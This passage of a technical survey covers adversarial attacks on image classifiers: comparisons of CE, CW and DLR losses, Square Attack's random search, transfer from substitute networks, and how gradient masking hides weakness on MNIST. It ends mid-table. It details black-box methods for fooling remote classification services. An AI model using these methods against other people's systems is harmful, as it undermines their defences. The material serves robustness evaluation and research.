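The case for DLR over CW rests on its worst results, and most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein compared the best result for each loss on each of their 43 networks. CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR, and never more than 5 points better. The average accuracies after each attack are much closer:

| Attack | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
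| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

With a fixed step size there is practically no difference between CW and DLR, and with APGD, DLR leads by about 0.9 points.

The largest gap between CW and DLR is on a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang, where the best PGD version reduced accuracy to 56.71% with CW and 35.15% with DLR. Softmax saturation can't explain this gap, because neither loss uses the softmax. The best step size was 2ε for both, which again suggests gradient masking. DLR evidently handles this masking better than CW, but it is unclear why. DLR doesn't overcome the problem entirely, since AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy to 26.93%.

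An attack's worst case matters when the network being tested is unknown. Across 49 networks, APGD-DLR-T was never more than 12 points behind the best attack in AutoAttack, while APGD-CE was up to 89 points behind. The 89-point gap occurred on a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues, which kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.00% under APGD-DLR-T. APGD-DLR-T fell furthest behind the other attacks on a network whose function is discontinuous, a form of masking covered in the section on gradients and queries.

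### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Croce and Hein ran the untargeted APGD-DLR with 5 restarts and APGD-DLR-T once for each of nine targets, so the targeted attack used up to 900 gradients per image and the untargeted one up to 500. The table compares the two attacks on networks from four defences that each have an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 version.

| Defence | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
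|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.75% | 90.57% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Wong and colleagues | 85.39% | 86.34% | 46.64% | 43.22% |
| TRADES | 93.96% | 93.58% | 54.04% | 53.10% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 94.54% | 94.16% | 44.50% | 41.16% |

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, sometimes by more than 12 points. On MNIST it was weaker on six of the nine networks, stronger on two and equal on one, despite its larger budget.

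An untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class has the highest score at each step. If that class can't overtake the correct one within the perturbation limit, the attack can fail even when another class could have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues' one-pixel example, in the section on PGD, shows this failure. A targeted attack tries every wrong class, including the one that would have worked. On CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts help little, but changing the target can still send the search in a different direction.

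On the Madry network, by contrast, the starting point matters a lot, which may explain why the targeted attack does worse. Suppose an image can be changed into only one other digit, and a run aimed at that digit succeeds with probability 0.1. APGD-DLR-T makes one such run and its other eight fail, so it succeeds with probability 0.1. If all five runs of the untargeted attack move toward that digit, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. Croce and Hein don't offer an explanation. They keep the targeted version in AutoAttack because Square Attack, also in the set, is stronger than either version on MNIST.

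### Why cross-entropy is still useful

A randomised classifier may label the same image differently on different runs, so an adversarial example that only just crosses the decision boundary can fail on the next run. Cross-entropy suits this case because maximising it minimises the network's confidence in the correct class, which makes the image more likely to stay misclassified when the randomness changes.

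Croce and Hein tested this on randomised CIFAR-10 defences in nine settings. In three, they averaged 20 gradients at the same image at each step, a technique called expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues had used against random defences. In the other six, where the random component had little influence, they made the adversarial examples without averaging. APGD-CE reduced accuracy more than untargeted APGD-DLR in all nine settings. The difference was 0.6 to 2.8 points with averaging and about 3.5 to 5.4 without, so randomness is probably not the only reason for it. AutoAttack includes both losses, so it covers saturated networks as well as random ones.

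### Newer losses

Yu and colleagues also improved on MIFPE with T-MIFPE, a loss that recomputes the scaling factor before every step to minimise a bound on the rounding error. On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 61.60% with cross-entropy, 60.47% with CW, 60.67% with DLR and 59.70% with T-MIFPE. The full AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 iterations, reduced it to 59.53%.

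They attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. This explanation is convincing for the network of Atzmon and colleagues, where cross-entropy fails almost completely. It is less certain where cross-entropy already works, because rescaling the logits also changes the weight of each wrong class in the gradient, which alone could make the attack stronger. MIFPE, which lacks the new scaling factor, did almost as well on the network of Carmon and colleagues, at 59.73%. On the four clearly labelled MNIST networks, T-MIFPE improved on cross-entropy by only 0.04 to 0.29 points, so the choice of loss matters little there.

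Al-Najjar and Jelasity combine the two standard losses, cross-entropy and DLR, in one run of APGD, which computes an initial gradient before its main loop. Their Variant A uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient and untargeted DLR for the main loop. Variant B swaps the two losses. Variant A+ adds a few steps at the start of the main loop that push the image away from a class with a low logit, the tenth-ranked in their tests. It switches to ordinary DLR once the choice of that class has settled.

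The table shows their results for one architecture on four photographic datasets at ε = 8/255. Each untargeted attack ran once for 100 steps. SVHN contains house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 70.28% | 44.06% | 68.27% | 37.43% |
| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 68.23% | 39.59% | 66.21% | 32.52% |
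| Variant B | 69.55% | 43.01% | 67.51% | 36.45% |
| Variant A | 67.67% | 39.00% | 65.11% | 31.44% |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 38.94% | 64.72% | 31.40% |
| APGD-DLR-T | 67.29% | 38.81% | 64.02% | 31.28% |

Variant A beat untargeted APGD-DLR in all twelve settings tested, and Variant A+ was slightly stronger than Variant A in each. On the CIFAR-10 network, Variant A+ took 275 seconds and APGD-DLR-T took 1,938 seconds, and their results differed by 0.15 points. The order of the losses matters, because Variant B was weaker than DLR alone in every setting where it was tested.

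Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test MNIST. Their method brings the strength of an untargeted attack close to that of the targeted one, which is less useful on MNIST, where the untargeted attack is often already stronger. On a fully saturated network, the initial cross-entropy gradient would be zero, so the first step would have no effect, but DLR would supply a usable gradient after that.

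## Square Attack: random search with square patches

Square Attack changes one square patch of the image at a time. It computes no gradient, so gradient masking does not disable it. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues built the method on random search, an optimisation technique that Rastrigin introduced in 1963.

### Random search

The attack measures its progress by the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong-class score. This is the CW loss with its sign reversed, so the attack tries to push it below zero. A run goes as follows:

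1. Choose a random starting image within the perturbation limit and query the network for its margin.
2. Propose a random change to the current image and clip the result to the allowed region.
3. Query the network on the proposed image.
4. If the margin has fallen, make the proposed image the current one. Otherwise discard it.
5. Stop if the network misclassifies the current image or the query budget has run out. Otherwise go back to line 2.

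Each proposal costs one query, which is a single forward pass through the network.

Random search keeps each accepted change in place while it looks for the next one. If 20 accepted proposals each lower the margin by 0.1, together they lower it by 2.0. A method that drew a new random image from the allowed region each time would have to find all 20 changes in a single draw.

The attack never accepts a higher margin, so it can get stuck at an image that no single proposal improves.

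### The ℓ∞ version

The attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide to the image. For each stripe, it randomly adds either +ε or −ε to every pixel in that column. A 28 by 28 image has 28 stripes, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible patterns. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes because they found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. On VGG-16, an undefended ImageNet network, the median successful attack took 1 query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

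Each proposal then changes a square window with side h. The attack picks the window's position uniformly at random from the positions where it fits inside the image. It then picks +2ε or −2ε at random, adds that value to every pixel in the window, and clips each pixel to its allowed interval.

The change is 2ε because no allowed interval is wider than that. Adding 2ε and then clipping therefore puts every pixel in the window at the upper end of its interval, while subtracting it puts them at the lower end. The initial stripes also put each pixel at one end of its interval, so every pixel is at an end throughout the run.

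This restriction follows an observation from earlier work that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change every pixel by the full ε in one direction or the other. It reduces the search to two possible values per pixel, but the attack then can't find an adversarial example that needs a value between them. PGD can stop at such values.

On MNIST, one end of the interval is often the original value. A positive window raises the black background to 0.3 and returns white strokes to 1, while a negative window returns the background to 0 and lowers the strokes to 0.7. A proposal can therefore undo part of an earlier change.

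### An accepted and a rejected proposal

In this invented example, ε = 0.3 and the image shows a 3. The current logits are 4.2 for the 3 and 3.0 for the 8, the wrong class with the highest logit, so the margin is 1.2. The table shows three pixels inside the windows of the next two proposals.

| Original value | Allowed interval | Current value | First proposal (+0.6) | Second proposal (−0.6) | Value kept |
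|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | [0, 0.3] | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | [0.2, 0.8] | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.0 | [0.7, 1.0] | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The network returns logits of 4.0 and 3.3 for the first proposal. The margin has fallen to 0.7, so the attack accepts the proposal, and all three pixels are now at the upper ends of their intervals.

For the second proposal, the network returns logits of 4.4 for the 3 and 3.5 for the 8. Both have risen, but the logit for the 3 has risen more, which would increase the margin from 0.7 to 0.9. The attack therefore discards the proposal and continues from the image with margin 0.7. If a later proposal gives logits of 3.6 and 3.7, the margin is −0.1, the network labels the image an 8, and the attack stops.

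Some queries are wasted because a proposal with a positive sign leaves the image unchanged if every pixel in the window is already at the upper end of its allowed range. When a small window falls inside a large patch from an earlier step, there is a 50% chance that the randomly chosen sign will have no effect.

### The window schedule

The windows start large and shrink during the run, much as the step size does in APGD. Each window covers a fraction p of the image, so its side in a 28 by 28 image is √(784p) pixels, rounded to the nearest whole number.

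Andriushchenko and colleagues halve p at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of a 10,000-query run. The table shows this schedule for the first 5,000 queries, with an initial p of 0.8.

| From query | p | √(784p) | Side of the window | Pixels in the window | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 25.04 | 25 | 625 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 17.71 | 18 | 324 | 121 |
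| 50 | 0.2 | 12.52 | 13 | 169 | 256 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 8.85 | 9 | 81 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 6.26 | 6 | 36 | 529 |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 4.43 | 4 | 16 | 625 |
| 4,000 | 0.0125 | 3.13 | 3 | 9 | 676 |

The first windows cover about four fifths of the image, so a single accepted proposal overwrites most of the stripes. By the end, each window covers only nine pixels, and the attack adjusts details of the perturbation.

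A 3 by 3 window has 676 possible positions and two possible signs, which gives 1,352 proposals. The last 1,000 queries sample these at random with replacement, so any particular proposal has about a 52% chance of being tried. A run can therefore end without trying a change that would have worked.

The final size depends on how an implementation handles the budget. The published rule rescales the schedule when the budget is not 10,000. AutoAttack does not, according to Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*. It uses 5,000 queries and an initial p of 0.8 but keeps the halving points of a 10,000-query run, as in the table above. Torchattacks adds another halving at query 500 and rescales by default. Depending on these choices, a 5,000-query run on MNIST ends with windows of one of three sizes:

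| Halving points | Not rescaled | Rescaled to 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3 × 3 | 2 × 2 |
| With the extra halving at 500 | 2 × 2 | 1 × 1 |

The Torchattacks code differs from the published algorithm in other small ways. It never places a window over the last row or column, which matters little on MNIST because the edges are usually empty. It also applies the same window and sign to every image in a batch, so the results for those images are not fully independent. Its default ε is 8/255, but the standard MNIST test uses 0.3.

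### How much the schedule matters

Square Attack sets the schedule for shrinking its windows before the run starts, so they shrink even if large ones are still improving the attack. APGD instead adjusts its step size according to its progress during the run.

Two studies reach different conclusions about how much this weakens the attack. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, moved the halving points and attacked three undefended ImageNet networks. On ResNet-50, the attack averaged 78 queries with the original points, 74 with slightly different ones, and 92 when most of the halvings came earlier. Wang concludes that the original schedule is not optimal but that changing it has a limited effect.

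Yatsura and colleagues replaced the schedule with a small neural network that chooses each window's size from the number of queries used so far and the recent success rate of proposals. A second small network chooses the window's colour. They trained both using the gradients of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Once trained, the attack needed only scores from its targets. It reduced robust accuracy by up to 5.6% more than the hand-designed schedules on other CIFAR-10 networks, and by up to 20% more on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

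The choice of targets probably explains much of the disagreement. An attack that succeeds after about 80 queries on average rarely reaches the later halvings, so changing their timing can hardly affect the result. Attacks on robust networks take more queries, so the schedule has more influence. The colour network may also account for part of the gain that Yatsura and colleagues report, although it would have only two values to choose from on greyscale MNIST images.

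Wang also tried changing several squares in each proposal. On ResNet-50, the average number of queries rose from 78 with one square to 102 with four and 194 with sixteen. One plausible reason is that the attack must accept or reject all the squares together, so a harmful square can cancel the benefit of a useful one.

The initial p seems to need little tuning on undefended networks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried ten values between 0.0125 and 0.4 on ResNet-50, and the attack averaged fewer than 140 queries with each. This matters for a black-box attack because testing many values on an unknown network would use up queries. However, they did not test 0.8, the value used in the MNIST schedule above.

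### Why the patches are square

The argument for squares starts from the first layer of a convolutional network. A filter of size s by s multiplies the pixels in a patch of that size by its weights and adds up the results. It repeats this at every position in the image. If the attack changes each pixel by at most ε, the filter's output at one position can change by at most

ε × the sum of the absolute weights on the pixels that changed

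This limit is highest when the whole patch lies inside the changed region. For a fixed number of changed pixels, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore look for the shape that contains as many complete filter patches as possible. A rectangle with sides a and b contains

(a − s + 1)(b − s + 1)

of them, as long as both sides are at least s. The table compares four rectangles that each cover 36 pixels.

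| Shape | Positions of a 3 × 3 filter | Positions of a 5 × 5 filter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 × 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 × 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 × 18 | 0 | 0 |

The square contains the most positions for both filters. Thirty-six pixels scattered over the image would usually contain none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the closest shape to it when the number of pixels is not a perfect square, contains the most filter positions of any shape made from axis-aligned rectangles.

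The proof concerns the largest possible change in a filter's output, which requires the sign of each pixel's change to match the sign of the filter's weight at that pixel. A window whose pixels all change with the same sign often can't meet this requirement. For example, the weights of an edge-detecting filter may add up to zero, in which case the filter responds to a uniform shift only along the window's border.

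Square Attack uses a single sign for the whole square because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every pixel of a 9 by 9 window. Moving all 81 pixels by 2ε in the same direction changes the loss by 81 × 2ε, to first order. If each pixel gets an independent random sign instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect is about √81 × 2ε = 9 × 2ε. The same cancellation makes random noise much weaker than an FGSM step.

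Neither argument applies fully to the Madry network. Its first layer uses three filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so each filter output depends on one pixel and is the same whether that pixel is changed alone or as part of a square. Squares could still have an advantage in the second layer, whose filters combine outputs from neighbouring positions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked three ImageNet networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters skip pixels instead of covering a solid patch. The attack succeeded on every image, with averages of 48 to 86 queries, so its success evidently doesn't depend on every filter having the standard form.

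### What each design choice contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by running variants of the attack against an undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images. They set ε = 0.05 and allowed at most 10,000 queries per image. Every variant had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the comparison covers only speed. Colour images have three channels (red, green and blue), and the standard attack draws one sign for each channel of the window.

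| Pixels changed | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | independent | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | independent | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| square | one per channel | independent random pixels | 91 | 26 |
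| square | one per channel | random squares | 90 | 20 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels into a square has the largest effect. With one sign per channel, it reduces the average from 339 queries to 73. Sharing the sign lowers the average from 153 to 73 when the pixels form a square, but only from 401 to 339 when they are scattered. This fits the argument about similar gradients, since scattered pixels are less likely to have them.

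The evidence for squares over rectangles is weaker. The rectangles had random side lengths, with an average area matching the square's. Before rounding, the standard deviation of their area was about 1.7 times the average, so many rectangles were far too small or too large for that stage of the run. This variation in size may partly explain the rise from 73 queries to 93.

The vertical stripes lower the average number of queries by about a fifth and the median by more than half compared with independent random pixels. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because in ten runs with different random seeds the average was 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2.

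SignHunter, the strongest competing attack in the same tests, searches for the signs of the gradient by changing blocks of pixels on a fixed grid. It needed an average of 129 queries for ResNet-50, with a median of 39. Squares with independent signs needed more queries on average (153) but had a lower median (15). Wang later measured an average of 78 queries for the standard Square Attack on the same kind of network, close to the original 73.

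All these figures come from an undefended network that classifies colour photographs. MNIST images have only one channel, so choosing a sign per channel is the same as choosing one sign for the whole window. The experiment also does not show whether squares help an attack break more images on a robust network, because every variant broke nearly all the images on this undefended one.

### What the convergence proof covers

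Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their random search converges to a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. The smallest expected gradient length over T steps is at most a constant divided by √T, so four times as many steps halve the bound. The image at a critical point need not have the lowest margin or even be misclassified, so the theorem does not guarantee that the search finds an adversarial example.

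The proof also relies on conditions that the attack does not meet:

- The loss must be smooth, which means that its gradient can't change abruptly. The Madry network's ReLUs and max-pooling break this condition, and the margin itself has a kink wherever the leading wrong class changes.
- There must be no projection. In practice, the attack clips every proposal to the allowed region.
- Every pixel in the window must have its own random sign. This is the variant that needed 153 queries in the ImageNet test. In the proof, its windows also wrap around the edges of the image.

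The bound also assumes that longer planned runs use shorter steps. The attack shrinks its windows, but a window can't be smaller than one pixel, and that pixel's value still changes by 2ε before clipping.

A counterexample shows why the proof fails for windows with a single sign. It needs a random change to have, on average, some effect along every possible direction of the gradient. Imagine a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard. Every 2 by 2 window covers two pixels of each kind, so if all four brighten by the same amount, the gains and losses cancel exactly. No such window has any first-order effect on the loss, wherever the attack puts it, even though the gradient is far from zero. (The formula printed in the paper has the exponent kl, for row k and column l, but the cancellation requires k + l.)

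The effects of the pixels in an odd-sided window do not cancel completely. A 3 by 3 window covers five pixels with one gradient sign and four with the other, which leaves a ninth of the effect it would have on a uniform gradient. Clipping can also prevent full cancellation, because it stops some pixels in the window from changing. The counterexample therefore rules out this proof for the attack, but it doesn't show that the attack gets stuck on real networks, whose gradients rarely form a chessboard pattern.

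### The ℓ2 version and targeted attacks

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker can't push every pixel to the end of an interval, because a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The ℓ2 version of Square Attack therefore moves part of the perturbation from one window to another. Each proposal takes these steps:

1. Choose two windows of the same size at random.
2. Set the perturbation in the second window to zero.
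3. Add a new pattern to the perturbation in the first window. One half of the pattern is positive and the other negative, and each half is strongest at its centre.
4. Rescale the first window so that the total length of the perturbation is ε again.

Squared lengths add, so if the perturbation has length 0.6 in the first window and 0.8 in the second, and the windows don't overlap, its length in the first window becomes √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0. When earlier clipping to [0, 1] has shortened the total, the attack also restores the lost length in the first window. It then clips the new image, which can shorten the perturbation again. The attack starts from a 5 by 5 grid of tiles with the same kind of pattern, and its windows are always at least three pixels wide.

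On ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 limit of 5, this version needed 616 queries on average and failed on 0.7% of the images. SimBA, which adds small changes in mutually perpendicular directions, averaged 582 queries but failed on 12.7%. These averages exclude failures, so Square Attack looks slower because it also breaks more of the difficult images. On the images that Square Attack, SimBA and a third method all broke, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

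For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replace the margin with the cross-entropy loss for the target class. The margin would compare the target with the highest-scoring other class. They suspect that when this other class changes often, successive updates cancel each other, an effect they saw mainly on ImageNet, which has many classes. On Inception v3, the targeted ℓ∞ attack needed 4,584 queries on average, compared with 197 for the untargeted one.

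## Gradients or queries: what each attack needs and where it fails

Whether an attack needs gradients or only scores affects what it costs and which defences can stop it.

### Cost per image

The table gives the most passes through the network that each attack makes for one image, at settings common in published tests.

| Attack | Setting | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 1 | 1 |
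| PGD | 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| APGD-DLR-T | 100 steps for each of 9 targets | 900 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |

A backward pass in an attack computes derivatives for the pixels but not for the weights, so it takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. FGSM therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 2 forward passes, APGD-DLR-T 1,800, PGD 4,000 and Square Attack 5,000. Square Attack takes the most arithmetic of the four on an image for which it finds no adversarial example, but it needs less memory because it doesn't store intermediate results for a backward pass.

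As with PGD, stopping at the first success saves little computation on a robust network. If Square Attack fails on 8,900 of 10,000 images, those images alone take 44.5 million forward passes.

### Forward passes and queries

An evaluator testing their own network pays only for computing time. They can process thousands of images in one batch and run as many passes as they want. An attacker targeting someone else's online service may have to pay for each query and wait for each answer, and may leave a record the operator can inspect.

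The attacker also can't send all the queries for an image at once, because each Square Attack proposal builds on the last accepted image. If a service allowed 10 queries per second, 5,000 queries would take more than eight minutes, and 44.5 million would take more than seven weeks. Square Attack can therefore be slow against a service even when it runs quickly as a robustness test.

The three gradient attacks, FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR, can't run directly on a service that returns no gradients. The attacker can instead run them on a substitute network, using the service only to build the substitute and to submit the finished images.

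### Transfer from a substitute network

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute using only the labels that a service returned:

1. Collect a small set of images and ask the service to label them.
2. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
3. For each image, compute the gradient of the substitute's output for the label the service gave. Add 0.1 times the sign of that gradient to the image, and keep both versions.
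4. Ask the service to label the new images, and train the substitute again on the larger set.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, which helps the substitute learn where the service's labels change. When Papernot and colleagues used random noise to choose the new images instead, the substitute failed to learn.

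The target was an MNIST classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically and ran remotely, with an accuracy of 94.97%. One substitute model started from 150 MNIST test images and reached 81.20% accuracy. Another started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad and reached only 67.00%. The classifier still mislabeled 84.24% of the FGSM images made with the first substitute at ε = 0.3, and 78.72% of those made with the second.

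This attack needs queries only to build the substitute, which the attacker can then use on any number of images, whereas Square Attack can use 10,000 queries on just two robust images.

Papernot and colleagues also tried nine substitute architectures against a network of their own at ε = 0.4. The transfer rate ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%. They describe the effect of the architecture as limited, but that range is large for an attacker who must choose an architecture in advance. The substitute's accuracy did not reliably predict its transfer rate. A substitute with 71.25% accuracy had a transfer rate of 43.48%, and one with 70.75% accuracy had a rate of 54.45%.

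*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applies the same method to five kinds of classifier. After ten rounds, the substitutes gave the same label as their targets on about 77% to 83% of the MNIST test images, except for the decision tree, where they agreed on 48%. A decision tree has no useful gradient, but an attacker can use the gradient of its substitute. Transfer can therefore get around gradient masking in the target, as long as the substitute has learned similar boundaries. Targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, transfer poorly, according to *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Learning* (2018).

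Transfer is much less effective against the Madry network. Madry and colleagues made adversarial images on two other networks, one with the same architecture and training but different initial weights, and one with a different architecture. The table shows the Madry network's accuracy at ε = 0.3, with white-box results for comparison.

| Attack | White-box | From the second copy | From the other architecture |
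|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | 95.7% | not reported |

The best transfer attack lowers the network's accuracy by 3.4 points, from 98.8% to 95.4%, while the best white-box attack lowers it by 9.5 points. Extra computation also helps transfer attacks much less. Going from 40 gradients per image to 2,000 lowers the network's accuracy by a further 3.9 points when PGD attacks it directly, but by only 0.3 points when PGD attacks the copy. The longer search probably exploits details of the copy that the network doesn't share.

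FGSM from the other architecture beat white-box FGSM by 20 images. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one can be a sign of gradient masking, but this difference is small, and white-box PGD did far better than either FGSM attack.

How the attacker trains the substitute also matters. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7-step PGD to attack an adversarially trained network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Images made on a normally trained network of the same size left 86.0% accuracy, images made on another adversarially trained network left 64.2%, and the white-box attack left 50.0%. A poor transfer result may therefore mean only that the attacker chose the wrong substitute.

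### Attacks that use scores or labels

Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient and then follow it as PGD does. The simplest estimate is a finite difference, which compares the loss L at two nearby images:

slope along u ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x)) / h

Here u is a direction in pixel space and h is a small step. Estimating the slope for each of MNIST's 784 pixels takes 785 queries, including one for the original image. An attack with 100 steps would need 78,500 queries.

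Later methods use fewer queries. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate the gradient from random directions that change many pixels at once. Bandits reuses its estimate from one step to the next and assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. ZO-signSGD steps in the direction given by the sign of an estimated gradient. Wang compared these methods with Square Attack on an undefended ResNet-50, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

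| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 8.7% | 1,335 |
| ZO-signSGD | 7.8% | 887 |
| Bandits | 3.4% | 854 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 78 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues found an error in the published Bandits code, which chose the images to attack without first standardising them. After fixing it, they measured a failure rate of 1.4% and an average of 727 queries on the same kind of network. This is better than Wang's result, but Bandits still needs about ten times as many queries as Square Attack.

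Square Attack and SignHunter belong to a different group, which tries out large changes and keeps the useful ones without following an estimated slope.

Label-only attacks use even less information. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, keeping only moves that leave the label wrong. The attack succeeds if the image gets within ε of the original. It starts from a misclassified image because the label alone doesn't show whether a change to a correctly classified image has brought it closer to a mistake.

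### Why estimated gradients can inherit masking

A finite difference measures the same local slope as a backward pass. If the loss is flat around the image, both give zero. Suppose that the margin depends on the value t of a single black pixel:

margin = 1 − 5 × max(0, t − 0.3)

At t = 0 the slope is zero. With h = 0.01, the finite difference is also zero, because the margin is 1 at both points. A random search that proposes t = 0.6 gets a margin of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the predicted label is wrong and the attack succeeds.

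Random search needs only some proposals to lower the margin, even if the function is flat, rough or discontinuous between the current image and the proposed one. It can still fail on a plateau. If every proposal led to a value below 0.3, the margin would stay at 1 and the attack would reject them all, but a finite difference with h = 0.5 would detect the drop. So the size of the change an attack tries matters, as well as whether it estimates a gradient.

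### ℓ2 attacks on the Madry network

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against ℓ∞ attacks and also tested it with PGD under an ℓ2 limit. They reported that its accuracy was still quite good at a limit of 4.5. Andriushchenko and colleagues later repeated the ℓ2 test with several black-box attacks, each with 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the network's accuracy under each attack.

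| Attack | ℓ2 limit 2.0 | ℓ2 limit 2.5 | ℓ2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

A single run of Square Attack reduces accuracy to almost zero at a limit of 3.0. Any change allowed at 3.0 is also allowed at 4.5, so the model is not robust at 4.5 either, although it seemed so when tested with PGD.

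Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace the problem to the threshold filters described in the section on PGD. These filters pass on no gradient for pixel values below a threshold, which was 0.3 in an MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against ℓ∞ attacks at ε = 0.3.

A black pixel can't rise above 0.3 under the ℓ∞ limit, so it can't activate the filter. The filter's zero gradient is accurate in this case, because no allowed change to that pixel has any effect. Under an ℓ2 limit the pixel can rise above 0.3 and activate the filter, but the gradient at 0 is still zero and doesn't reflect this. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss and found it resembled a step function.

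Raising n black pixels by 0.3 produces a change of length 0.3√n, so an attack with a limit of 2.5 can bring 69 of them to the threshold. PGD has no gradient to push them there. It can still use pixels that already activate a filter, such as those in white strokes, which may be why it succeeds on some images.

SignHunter instead fails because its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount. With 784 pixels and an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, that amount is 2.5/√784 = 0.089, so no black pixel gets near 0.3. Even at a limit of 3.0, the change is only 0.107. Although the attack uses no gradient, it does worse than PGD because it never tries the larger pixel changes needed to fool the classifier.

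SimBA changed one pixel at a time by 0.5 in this test, which is enough to cross the threshold. However, it can't undo a change that turns out to be unhelpful, and 25 changes of 0.5 use up the whole limit of 2.5. Square Attack can move its perturbation from one part of the image to another.

Bandits fits the simple account less well, because it estimates gradients yet slightly outperforms PGD with 100 restarts at the two larger limits. Its probes may be large enough to detect some of the steps in the loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tuned Bandits and SimBA with a grid search for this test but ran Square Attack with its usual setting, which favoured Bandits and SimBA.

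Label-only attacks expose the same masking. Tramèr and Boneh tested their ℓ∞-trained network on 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and the label-only Boundary Attack, at an ℓ2 limit of 2. The network had high accuracy under the gradient attacks, but it classified only 11.3% of the images correctly under every attack.

They then trained networks against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes), and these networks also learned threshold filters. The network trained on the strongest of the three attacks for each image had seemed to resist gradient-based attacks, but it kept only 52% accuracy under gradient-free ones. Adversarial training with strong gradient attacks can therefore produce gradient masking, because hiding the gradient can lower the training loss.

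*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) supports this explanation with other MNIST networks. Networks with more threshold filters were more vulnerable to label-only ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and a training method that produced fewer of these filters made networks more resistant. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the mechanism Tramèr and Boneh describe.

### Rough losses on MNIST

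Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, the two defences from the section on Auto-PGD, produce loss surfaces on which PGD often gets stuck. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a network trained with each defence under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, using up to 20,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Clean logit pairing | Logit squeezing |
|---|---|---|
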